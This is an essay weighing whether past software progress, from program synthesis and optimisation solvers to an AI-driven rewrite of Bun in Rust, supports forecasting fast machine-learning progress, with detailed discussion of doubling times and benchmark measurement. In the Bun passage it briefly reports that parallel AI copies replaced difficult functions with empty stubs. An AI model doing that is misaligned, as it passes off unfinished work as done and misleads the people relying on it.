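# Whether two decades of software progress support extrapolating rapid progress in machine learning

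## The argument and its premises

People often argue that machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs derive their behaviour from data, will keep improving fast. They base this on comparisons of software from two dates about twenty years apart, which show a large gain in what programs can do. Tools that write code for programmers are a good example of this gain.

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, presented a programming language named SKETCH in October 2006. The programmer wrote a slow but straightforward version of a function, along with a partial program that had holes in place of the difficult pieces. A solver then filled the holes so that the two versions agreed on every possible input. In one small example, the programmer supplied a one-line formula for finding the rightmost zero in a string of bits, with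 two constants missing, and the solver found that they were 0 and 1. The hardest test was the AES encryption standard, for which the solver took about an hour to produce a lookup table of 32,768 bits. The resulting code ran less than 10% slower than a hand-tuned version. Everyday editors of the period offered much less. In the Java editor described in Eclipse's *Content/Code Assist*, pressing Ctrl and Space opened a list of possible completions.

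Twenty years later, Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described translating an entire product from one programming language to another. Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Up to about 64 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, worked in parallel and translated it into Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised, and changed the instructions when the copies disrupted each other's work or replaced troublesome functions with empty stubs. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The Rust version passed Bun's entire existing test suite of over a million checks, but the tests missed 19 known faults that had to be fixed afterwards. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so the one-year guess comes from an interested party. There is stronger evidence that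 the Rust version works. Willison (2026), a software blogger, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's released coding tool and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

People infer that if software went from filling in constants to translating half a million lines in twenty years, AI has a great deal of rapid progress still ahead. The same form of argument has also produced slow forecasts. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed in 2012 that his area of AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) gives a simple extrapolation from several such guesses, which puts human-level AI more than a century away.

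### Programs, training and doubling times

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a class of problems, and a program is a set of instructions that makes a computer carry out such procedures. In classical software, people write the procedure themselves. SKETCH is classical in this sense even though it produces code. One part of its solver proposes constants that work on the inputs tried so far, and another part searches for an input on which they fail. The solver adds each failing input to the list that the constants must satisfy, then repeats the process. This loop ran 655 times for AES. When the search finds no failing input, the program is guaranteed to be correct on all inputs.

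In machine learning, people instead write a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody writes the rules the trained model uses to translate Zig into Rust, and nothing guarantees that the translation is correct, which is why Bun's test suite mattered so much.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, and a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP. Larger datasets and more intricate models both require more compute, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025). Its figures are somewhat uncertain estimates from the AI literature. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule,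 used to compare systems. Because compute is an input to training and benchmark scores describe the output, a trend in one does not guarantee a trend in the other, though the two often rise together.

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual way to state the speed is the doubling time D. A quantity that doubles every D years grows in T years by a factor F = 2^(T/D), and solving for D gives

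D = T × ln 2 / ln F

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take two well-known AI systems. Training AlexNet, an image-recognition system of 2012, took 470 petaFLOP; training PaLM, a Google language model of 2022, took about 2.5 billion. So F is about 5.3 million and T is 10 years. The logarithm of 5.3 million is about 15.5, and D comes to 0.45 years, or 5.4 months.

A second pair of systems gives a slightly different doubling time. HumanProgress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* reports a 100-million-fold increase over the 11 years from AlexNet to Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, or a doubling every 5.0 months. The trend across notable systems generally is nearer six months, as the title indicates. These small differences compound over time. Ten years of doubling every six months gives a factor of about one million, while the AlexNet-to-PaLM rate gives five million.

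Another weakness of the formula is that it gives a doubling time for any two points, whether or not growth between them was exponential. In a twenty-year comparison, a sudden jump in the last two years gives the same doubling time as a steady climb over the whole period if the total growth is the same.

### Roser's look back

Max Roser made the argument from past progress for a general audience in *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), an essay for Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run data on global problems. He writes that he retraces the history of computers and AI to see what we can expect for the future.

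Roser first cites a chart of AI performance over roughly two decades in areas such as handwriting recognition, speech recognition and language understanding. The chart sets the first AI system's score in each area at −100 and the human score at 0, so a line rises above zero when machines beat people on that test. By 2022 every line had crossed zero. He also cites the growth of training compute since the 1940s, which doubled about every 20 months for six decades and has doubled about every six months since about 2010. Roser names compute as one of three fundamental factors behind capability, along with algorithms and data, and observes that systems became more powerful as compute rose. He sees "no signs" that the trends will hit limits soon, and he expects the impact of AI to keep growing.

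A companion article, Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, adds a causal step to the argument. AI got this far with little funding and scientific effort, and both have since increased substantially.

Roser gives no date of his own for human-level AI but reports an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who asked when training compute might match the computation of a human brain and gave a 50% probability of "transformative" AI by 2040. He also leaves open whether progress in language would slow down or even end. Much of his caution is in the endnotes, where he concedes that the apparent speed of progress in an area depends partly on when researchers began testing it; progress in language understanding would look much slower if they had started much earlier. He warns that systems which beat people on a benchmark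 can fail in surprising ways outside it. He also cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that growth in training compute will return to its older, slower rate, most probably in the early 2030s. That estimate is slightly at odds with the "no signs" of the main text, unless "soon" means less than about ten years.

### Five premises

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala sorted predictions about AI into types. One type is the plan, which predicts that someone who takes a specific course, such as scanning a brain and simulating the scan, will reach a particular goal. A reader can examine a plan by asking whether each step would work. The twenty-year comparison contains no such steps and no account of how the next gains will come about. Its force therefore depends on whether the past is a good guide to the future, which requires five premises.

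1. Software capability rose over the period by an amount that someone can measure.
2. The rise in the software under comparison is evidence about machine learning.
3. Whatever caused the rise will continue.
4. The curve that fits the past will hold over the forecast period.
5. No base rate from comparable cases outweighs the trend.

The premise about measurement fails if the two dates share no common scale, or if the size of the gain depends on which example is chosen. The second can easily happen, as speech recognition shows. In July 2006 a Microsoft presenter publicly dictated a letter to the new Windows Vista. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft's New Voice Recognition Software Suffers Public Glitch* (2006), "Dear mom" came out as "Dear aunt", and attempts to correct the error ended in "double the killer delete select all". An engineer at Microsoft (2006) blamed a probable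 audio fault in that build and reported 99% accuracy in daily use. Progress since 2006 looks enormous if the demonstration is the baseline, but the engineer's figure leaves almost no room for improvement. Neither is a controlled measurement. The coding example has the same problem. The 2026 tool is far ahead of SKETCH in number of lines, but SKETCH proved its output correct, while Claude's translation needed 19 repairs.

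A gain in software, even a well-measured one, would give no information about machine learning if it came from methods that machine learning does not use, or from a switch between methods. SKETCH's abilities came from progress in satisfiability solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, whereas Claude's came from training. Comparing them therefore shows that one technique replaced another, but gives no rate of improvement for either. One replacement in twenty years is also a very small sample for predicting when the next will come, even if defenders of the extrapolation are right that software advances by replacement and that researchers will find something new when the present technique stops yielding gains.

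The premise about causes fails if an input that grew in the past cannot keep growing, or if the gains came from a step that people can take only once. The growth in investment that Roser describes should produce more progress, but a field can multiply its budget many times over only while that budget is small. Better algorithms may partly make up for slower growth in investment. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that developers need several times less training compute each year to reach the same capability, but warns against trusting the specific numbers. It is also unclear whether algorithms would keep improving at that pace if compute stopped growing. If they would not, a limit on compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

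Even if the causes persist, the shape of the curve can change, because the same causes may produce smaller and smaller gains. An S-curve rises almost exponentially at first and later levels off, and its early part is hard to tell from an exponential. The premise about the curve is false if growth falls below the exponential trend before the forecast period ends. Roser's endnote on compute shows how much a slowdown can matter even if growth never levels off. If training compute doubled every six months for twenty years from 2022, it would grow by a factor of about a trillion. If it did so only until 2030 and then doubled every 20 months, it would grow by a factor of about ten million over the same twenty years. The two paths are identical up to 2030, so no data from before then could distinguish them.

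The remaining premise is that no base rate from past technologies outweighs the direct evidence for continued rapid progress. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If most technologies that once improved this fast, or attracted this much excitement, later stalled, a forecaster should consider continued rapid progress less likely, even without knowing what would stop it. The premise is false if such a class exists, resembles machine learning closely enough, and has a bad enough record to outweigh the direct evidence. Disputes about the premise are usually about which cases belong in the class.

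### Weak, middle and strong conclusions

How strong the premises must be depends on the conclusion. The weak conclusion is that machine learning will make some further progress. The middle one is that progress will continue at its present rate for a few years, and the strong one is that it will continue at that rate for decades. People easily shift between these because the phrase "AI will keep improving" fits all three.

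The weak conclusion requires only that the causes of progress will not all stop at once. It does not depend on an exact measurement or a particular curve. Roser's evidence easily supports it. The conclusion also holds if benchmarks exaggerate progress, as long as some of the progress is real.

The middle conclusion depends on the rate itself being right. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, drew a conclusion of this kind in 2025. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI system completes with 50% reliability. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, and METR extrapolated that in under five years AI systems would complete, on their own, a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Such a forecast depends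 on the causes and the curve holding for about as long as the record behind it. Slow-acting limits may not take effect in that time. An error in the doubling time matters more, because five years of doubling every seven months gives between eight and nine doublings, a factor of about 380, whereas doubling every ten months gives six, a factor of 64.

Twenty years at the same rate is 34 doublings, or a factor of some 20 billion. A system that could do one-hour tasks at the start would end with tasks of more than two million years. Nobody could set such a task or time a person doing it, so the strong conclusion cannot be a literal reading of this curve. Its defenders have to say what "the present rate" would mean once task length no longer makes sense as a unit. They also need the causes of progress to last several times longer than the record used to identify them, and objections based on S-curves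 or poor base rates are strongest over such long spans.

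## Old and new solvers on the same problems

Optimisation software, unlike dictation and code-writing tools, can be measured on a fixed scale across twenty years. Researchers still have many of the problems people wanted to solve around 2001 and working copies of the programs from that time, so they can run old and new programs on identical inputs and compare the times.

### Three kinds of exact problem

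A linear program is a mathematical problem, not a piece of software. It asks for the quantities that make some total as large or as small as possible, where the total and all the limits are weighted sums. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, writes the general form as

minimise cᵀx subject to Ax = b and l ≤ x ≤ u

where x is the list of quantities to choose, c holds the cost of each, A and b express the limits on resources, and l and u are the lowest and highest permitted values.

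Suppose a workshop earns $500 on a desk and $400 on a cupboard. A desk takes 6 hours of work and 1 sheet of wood, and a cupboard takes 4 hours and 2 sheets. The workshop has 24 hours and 6 sheets. With x desks and y cupboards, the problem is to maximise 500x + 400y subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 and x + 2y ≤ 6, with neither quantity below zero. The best answer is 3 desks and 1.5 cupboards, which earns $2,100.

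The workshop cannot sell half a cupboard, so its problem is a mixed-integer program, in which some or all of the quantities must be whole numbers. The best whole-number plan is 4 desks and no cupboards, which earns $2,000. Rounding does not find this plan, because one cupboard instead of 1.5 reduces earnings to $1,900 and two cupboards would take 26 hours.

Solvers find such plans by branch and bound. The solver first solves the problem without the whole-number requirement. It then picks a quantity that came out fractional and splits the problem in two, here into "at most 1 cupboard" and "at least 2 cupboards", and repeats this until no remaining branch can beat the best whole-number plan found so far. The workshop's problem takes five subproblems, or nodes, including the original. A better solver might add the limit x + y ≤ 4, which every feasible whole-number plan satisfies but the plan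 with 1.5 cupboards does not. The first node then gives 4 desks. Optimisers call such a limit a cutting plane. A large problem can have millions of nodes, so a good cutting plane can save far more time than a faster processor.

The solver in SKETCH is based on Boolean satisfiability, the problem of assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause in a list is true. For example, the clauses "a or b", "not a or b" and "not b or c" are all true if b and c are true. If the list also contains "not b or not c", no assignment works. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign values to n variables, so a solver must rule out huge numbers of them at once.

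These problems suit a comparison across decades because each has an exact statement and a definite answer. Two solvers that finish the same mixed-integer problem must reach the same best value, so they differ only in running time. Researchers can also run both solvers on the same computer to separate the effect of better software from that of faster machines.

### Linear and mixed-integer solvers, 2001 to 2020

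In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared old and new commercial solvers on the same problems. The old solvers were CPLEX 7.0 and Xpress 14.10, plus MOSEK 3.2 for linear programs only. The new ones were CPLEX 12.10, Xpress 8.11 and Gurobi 9.0, plus MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4 for linear programs only. Because good commercial solvers can differ by a factor of 1,000 on a single problem, even when their average speeds are similar, they used the best time in each group for each problem, as if the user always knew which solver to pick.

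They tested 60 linear programs, most of them from established benchmark lists, and 339 mixed-integer programs from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, a public collection. They left out mixed-integer problems that the new solvers could not finish in six hours. They also left out problems that the old solvers finished in under ten seconds and the new ones in under one second, because their timing was too coarse to give a meaningful ratio. Both choices favour a large measured gain. There has been no progress on some of the hard problems they left out, and five problems from the 2003 edition still had no proven best solution despite substantial effort.

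To measure the contribution of hardware, they ran the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern Intel i7. On 33 linear programs, the i7 was 21 times faster on average, ranging from 16 to nearly 47. In a second test, on network-flow problems, it averaged 20 times faster when otherwise idle and about half that when other work kept all its cores busy. They settled on a hardware speedup of about 20 times.

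They then ran both groups of solvers on the i7. The old and new solvers both finished 56 of the linear programs and 105 of the mixed-integer programs within 24 hours. On these, the new software was about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones. Multiplying by the hardware factor gives totals of about 180 and 1,000. The formula for doubling time, with T = 20 years, turns these factors into rates:

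| | Factor over 20 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 | 4.6 years |
| Linear-programming algorithms | 9 | 6.3 years |
| Linear programming, total | 180 | 2.7 years |
| Mixed-integer algorithms | 50 | 3.5 years |
| Mixed-integer programming, total | 1,000 | 2.0 years |

Speed-ups on individual problems varied widely around the averages. Koch and colleagues list nine mixed-integer problems that they timed with old software on the Pentium III and new software on the i7. The smallest speed-up was 33 and the largest 43,725. On the problem with the largest speed-up, the old software took 32 hours and searched 28,354 nodes, while the new software finished at the first node in under three seconds. The median speed-up is 209 and the arithmetic mean is about 6,800. For their headline factors, Koch and colleagues used a form of geometric mean, which gives much less weight to extreme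 cases. An ordinary geometric mean of these nine speed-ups is about 565.

For many problems, nobody can compute a speed-up. Of the 240 problems Koch and colleagues used from the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, 149 could not be solved by any old solver within 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average on these problems and finished 123 of them in less than ten minutes. Dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds gives 830, but this number means little because nobody knows how much longer the old solvers would have needed. The apparent overall gain also depends on the time limit and on how failures are counted. If an unsolved problem counts as taking the time allowed, a limit of one hour gives a factor of 37 and a limit of 24 hours gives 335. Counting each failure as a hundred times the 24-hour limit raises the factor to 8,125. Koch and colleagues therefore report the factor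 of 50 and the 149 newly solvable problems separately.

These newly solvable problems also show that hardware and algorithms are not interchangeable. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so a machine twelve times faster would have let them solve only 14 more within two hours. Better algorithms solved many that the old solvers could not have solved in that time on any plausible machine. Koch and colleagues found that algorithms almost always made the difference between unsolvable and solved, and that once a problem had become easy, further gains came mostly from hardware.

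The factor of 50 may be somewhat too high. Solver companies tune their products on MIPLIB, so the new solvers had an advantage on these problems. They could also use up to eight processor threads, while the old mixed-integer solvers used one, so some of the "algorithmic" gain required multi-core chips. On the other hand, the factor leaves out the 149 problems where progress was greatest. It is a careful measurement of part of the improvement, and no single number covers the rest.

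### New software on an old computer

For satisfiability, researchers tested the separation of hardware and software more directly. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem and 512 megabytes of memory. These are the numbers of problems solved out of 200:

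| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New software on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, while old software on the new computer solved 80. When Fichte and colleagues counted every problem that at least one solver in a group could finish, both combinations reached 124. They concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Bixby makes a much stronger claim for mixed-integer programming, estimating that current software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times as fast as 1991 software on a current machine. He based this estimate on chained speed-ups that were far larger than those from direct comparisons, and he co-founded Gurobi, which sells such software.

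The satisfiability results also show why "half hardware, half software" is a poor description. Old solvers on the old computer solved 53 problems on average. The new computer alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but the two together added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The exact ratio means little because a count of solved problems is not a proportional scale, but new solvers clearly depend on new machines. MapleSat19 won a 2019 competition and was the best of the six solvers on the 2019 computer, but it was the worst of the new solvers on the 1999 computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect its developers tuned it for modern hardware.

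Hanson suggests in *why does hardware grow like algorithms* that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which researchers cannot explore until computers are fast enough. If so, algorithmic progress would slow when hardware progress does, even though gains measured on a single computer are counted entirely as software progress. Evidence from optimisation only partly fits this. Koch and colleagues report that by 2020 hardware was no longer adding much speed for solvers, yet each new release still brought significant algorithmic gains. Algorithmic progress could still slow after a delay.

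The outcome also depends on the choice of old solvers. In the late 1990s the field moved from plain backtracking to conflict-driven clause learning, in which a solver works out why a partial choice of values failed and records the reason as a new clause to avoid the same dead end later. All three old solvers in the experiment already did this. Donald Knuth has written solvers of both kinds in the same plain style, so comparing them shows the effect of the change. On the 2019 computer, his backtracking solver finished 4 problems, or 45 with a step that simplifies the problem first. His clause-learning solver finished 98, or 104 with simplification. If Fichte and colleagues had chosen backtracking solvers from a few years earlier, software would have won easily.

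### The factor of 43 million

Arguments about software progress often cite a far larger number than any of these. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reported that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance much more than faster processors had. In a passage reproduced by Slashdot, the council acknowledged that progress in speech recognition, translation and chess was difficult to quantify because it was partly a matter of quality. It therefore gave "just one example" from numerical computing, which it credited to the Berlin mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011) repeated the resulting speedup factor of 43 million, which is about 1,000 from processors multiplied by about 43,000 from algorithms.

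Bixby's slides describe what appears to be the same model, a linear program with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On a single Pentium 4 computer, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59 seconds. The ratio of the first time to the last is about 43,500, so the algorithmic factor was measured. The 82-year figure is almost exactly 1,000 times 29.8 days, which suggests that someone calculated it from an estimate of hardware progress rather than measuring it.

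The 43-million-fold gain on the production-planning model over 15 years is a doubling every seven months, the same pace that METR later found for the time horizon of AI systems. This match does not show that classical software and machine learning improve at about the same rate, because the total speedup for linear programming in Koch and colleagues' study doubled only every 2.7 years. Part of the difference comes from the choice of model. A wider study by Bixby, which Koch and colleagues summarise, found that algorithms sped up linear programming by a factor of about 1,000 from 1987 to 2001. The algorithmic factor on the production-planning model was about forty times larger over nearly the same period.

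The rest of the difference comes from the choice of period. Bixby warned in 2017 that linear-programming algorithms had made "little progress since 2004". Koch and colleagues' factor of 9 is consistent with this, since it includes the years before 2004 and the benefit of parallel processing, and they also found little theoretical progress. Someone who extended the 1987 to 2001 trend for another twenty years would have expected algorithms to become about 19,000 times faster, rather than the measured 9 times.

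Extrapolating from a slow period would have failed too. Bixby recalls that in the mid-1980s people thought linear-programming software had gone about as far as it could. But in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar had published a paper on interior-point methods, which move through the middle of the set of possible answers instead of along its edges. Programs that used these methods became much faster in the 1990s, and the older simplex method unexpectedly kept up.

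Even for the same product over the same period, the method of calculation can change the measured speed-up by a factor of several hundred. The blog post *algorithms vs moores law* (2015) quotes another of Grötschel's figures from the advisers' report, an algorithmic gain of roughly 30,000 for mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008. Bixby's slides give a very similar figure for CPLEX, 29,530, which he obtained by multiplying the speed-ups between successive versions. A direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions, which Koch and colleagues also cite, gave an average speed-up of 67.9. The chained figure implies that solver speed doubled about every 14 months, while the direct comparison implies that it doubled about every 2.6 years.

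Time limits probably explain much of the gap. In the direct comparison, the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within its limit of about eight hours, so its running time on the rest is unknown. A chain of comparisons between consecutive versions can include gains on a hard problem as soon as it becomes solvable. But the chain combines gains on different problems, so their product may not match the improvement on any single problem.

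### How typical are the solvers?

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected broader evidence, covering satisfiability, games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (which includes linear and mixed-integer programming) and machine learning. In many of these areas, algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as hardware had. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, with hardware responsible for perhaps half of the gain. Go programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap in Go) a year. Factoring records had grown by 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the computing time used had also grown about ten-thousand-fold, so the contribution of better methods was unclear.

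Grace warned that the best-known examples may be well known because they improved quickly. She thought that Grötschel's production-planning model had "very likely" been chosen for its large speed-up, and that the physics simulations came from a document meant to win support for such work. She therefore preferred competitions, where the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows the results.

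Grace's satisfiability data show how much measured progress depends on the choice of problems. In the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. João Marques-Silva compiled a separate table of selected problems to illustrate fast progress. The solution time for one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. Some of that gain may have come from faster hardware, since Grace could not tell which machines he used. The same table includes a problem that no solver finished within the time limit in any year.

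Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced the problem of selection by starting from textbooks. From 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they identified 113 algorithm families, each containing all the algorithms for one underlying problem, such as sorting a list. They counted an improvement if it lowered the number of steps needed in the worst case as the input grows. For example, if the number of steps falls from n² to n log n, an input of a million items needs roughly 50,000 times fewer steps.

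Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because a method whose number of steps grew far more slowly with input size replaced one whose steps grew exponentially. The median family improved faster on larger inputs, by 6% a year for a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 12, 5 and 2.8 years. For a million items, 30% of families improved faster than hardware.

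An average over all families would be misleading. If 14 out of 100 families improve by 1,000% a year and the other 86 stand still, the average improvement is 140% a year, although most families have not changed. Someone who picks a celebrated example is likely to pick one of the 14, and may then choose the most impressive problem in that family and the best years in its history. Each choice raises the apparent rate, and all of them raised the factor of 43 million. Koch and colleagues' factors have less of this bias because they come from many problems and include weaker years, but some remains because people study linear and mixed-integer programming partly for how much they improved.

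Yearly rates can also give a false impression of steady progress. Sherry and Thompson give the example of finding the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 the standard method took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 researchers had reduced this to about n, a 10¹²-fold improvement for a million numbers. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because any method has to read every number at least once. Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms typically improve in big, infrequent jumps, whereas hardware improved smoothly.

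Their survey misses some real progress, however. It counts a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement, because the problem would remain impractical to solve for large inputs. But the known general methods for satisfiability and mixed-integer programming all have exponential worst cases, so most of the gains that Koch and Fichte and their colleagues measured would not count. The survey also leaves out approximate methods. Its finding that nearly half of families hardly improved therefore applies to worst-case guarantees for exact algorithms, and everyday performance may have improved more widely.

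### From solvers to machine learning

On the same computer and the same problems, mixed-integer solvers became 50 times faster over two decades and were still improving at the end, so faster computers do not explain the gain. Researchers can keep finding better methods for a long time, even in a mature field. This makes it more plausible that machine learning will make some further progress, which is the weak conclusion.

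Two decades of software progress do not support extrapolating a particular rate of progress in machine learning. The total speedup in mixed-integer programming, one of the great successes of classical software, was a factor of 1,000 in twenty years. At a doubling every six months, training compute for notable AI systems grows by that factor in five years. The comparison is loose, since training compute is an input and solver speed is a result. But an argument from classical software to a doubling every few months has to rely on examples like the production-planning model, which the broader studies show was very unusual.

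The causes of progress also differ between the two fields. Mixed-integer solvers improved through cutting planes, better ways of simplifying a problem before the search, and many small techniques that exploit special structure. None of these makes a neural network learn better. The two fields also share the hardware trend only partly. Graphics processors were central to the rise of neural networks, but according to Koch and colleagues, no leading solver used them as of 2020, because these chips suit dense calculations and solvers work mostly with tables of numbers that are nearly all zeros. Algorithmic progress in machine learning therefore has to be measured separately.

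Improvement also means something different in the two fields. A solver speed-up compares the time that two programs need to reach the same answer, whereas machine learning impresses people mainly because it now does things that no earlier program could do at any speed. The closest parallel in the solver studies is the set of 149 problems that the old programs could not solve, for which Koch and colleagues could not compute a meaningful speed-up.

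Grace's 2013 survey is a small test of whether rates of progress carry over from one field to another. She found that some mixed-integer algorithms had roughly doubled in speed every year, while many forms of machine learning were making steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy. She noted faster recent progress in some vision tasks, where AlexNet had just won a major competition. AI Impacts later added a note to its summary of her work that machine learning had seen more progress as of 2017. The solver trend would have been better evidence than machine learning's own record that rapid progress was possible, but it contained no information about neural networks or when they would start to improve quickly.

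The second premise, that gains in classical software are evidence about machine learning, therefore holds only in a weak form. Classical software shows that long runs of improvement happen and that they vary greatly between fields, but a forecast at a stated rate needs evidence from machine learning itself. Extrapolating linear programming's trend up to 2001 would have overstated its progress over the next twenty years by a factor of about 2,000, and there is no reason to expect that trend to be a better guide to a field with different methods.

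## Measuring machine learning when the tests keep changing

Koch and colleagues could measure progress in solvers because programs from 2001 and 2020 could both solve many of the same problems. Machine learning has no such set of problems spanning twenty years. A handwriting recogniser from 2006 could not attempt to repair a computer program, and today's models have passed the human score on the recognition tests of that period. Researchers replace a test once it stops being hard, so each test tracks progress for only a short period, and these periods partly overlap.

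Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which cannot fall below zero or rise above 100, so they can hide differences between very weak models and between very strong ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both answer nearly every question correctly on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning. WinoGrande is saturated for these models, meaning that their scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish them.

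Roser's chart does not solve this problem, because the tests it shows together do not share a common scale. Its starting value of −100 stands for whatever the first system in each area could do, so a 50-point rise in speech recognition need not equal a 50-point rise in language understanding.

### The same gain in different units

Even on a single test, the size of an improvement depends on the unit. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% is one percentage point, but it also halves the errors and raises the odds (successes per failure) from 49 to 99.

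| Change in accuracy | Points gained | Errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 2% | 1.04 |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 34% | 2.03 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 2.02 |

The last row matches the first in percentage points and the second in odds. The right unit depends on the use. If a person checks every answer anyway, one error fewer per hundred saves little work. But if a system must take a hundred steps in a row without a mistake, and mistakes are independent, raising accuracy per step from 98% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 13% to 37%.

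The choice of unit can also affect whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score was 0.5% soon after its release in March 2026, 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September. Progress looks steady in percentage points, with gains of about 30 and 33. It seems to slow when measured as a ratio, because the score rose sixtyfold and then only twofold. It seems to accelerate when measured by the remaining distance to a full score, which shrank by 30% and then by 47%.

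### How long recent benchmarks lasted

The September score on ARC-AGI-3 came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it depends heavily on the harness, the program that presents each task to the model and carries out its moves. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported same-day scores of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. After six months, the benchmark still had room to measure progress with the first harness but almost none with the second.

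The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated. The launch score is for 50 problems, while Astra's is for a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A faulty answer key can mark correct work as wrong, so the early score may have been somewhat too low, though hardly by enough to explain most of the rise.

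Errors can also make a benchmark useless before any model solves it. SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, asks models to fix real faults in software. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, about a quarter of the set. At least 59.4% of those, or about one in six of all the problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. High scores were therefore partly due to memorization, and faulty tests explained part of the gap between those scores and 100%.

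### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

One way around short-lived tests is to link them through the models that took more than one. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all the possible pairs. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and a that give predicted scores closest to all the known scores.

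An invented example shows how the linking works. Suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have a slope of 1, and the easy one has difficulty 0. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 95% on it, so the formula gives B a capability of 2.94. B also scores 20% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4.33. Model C was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 80%, so its capability is 5.72. A and C were never tested on the same benchmark, but B's scores on both link them, and the formula predicts that A would score about 1% on the hard one.

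The case also shows that the method is sensitive to small changes in scores near a benchmark's ceiling. If B had scored 98% instead of 95% on the easy benchmark, C's estimated capability would be 6.66. That three-point change shifts every estimate above it by almost a whole unit. The same thing happens near the floor, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well.

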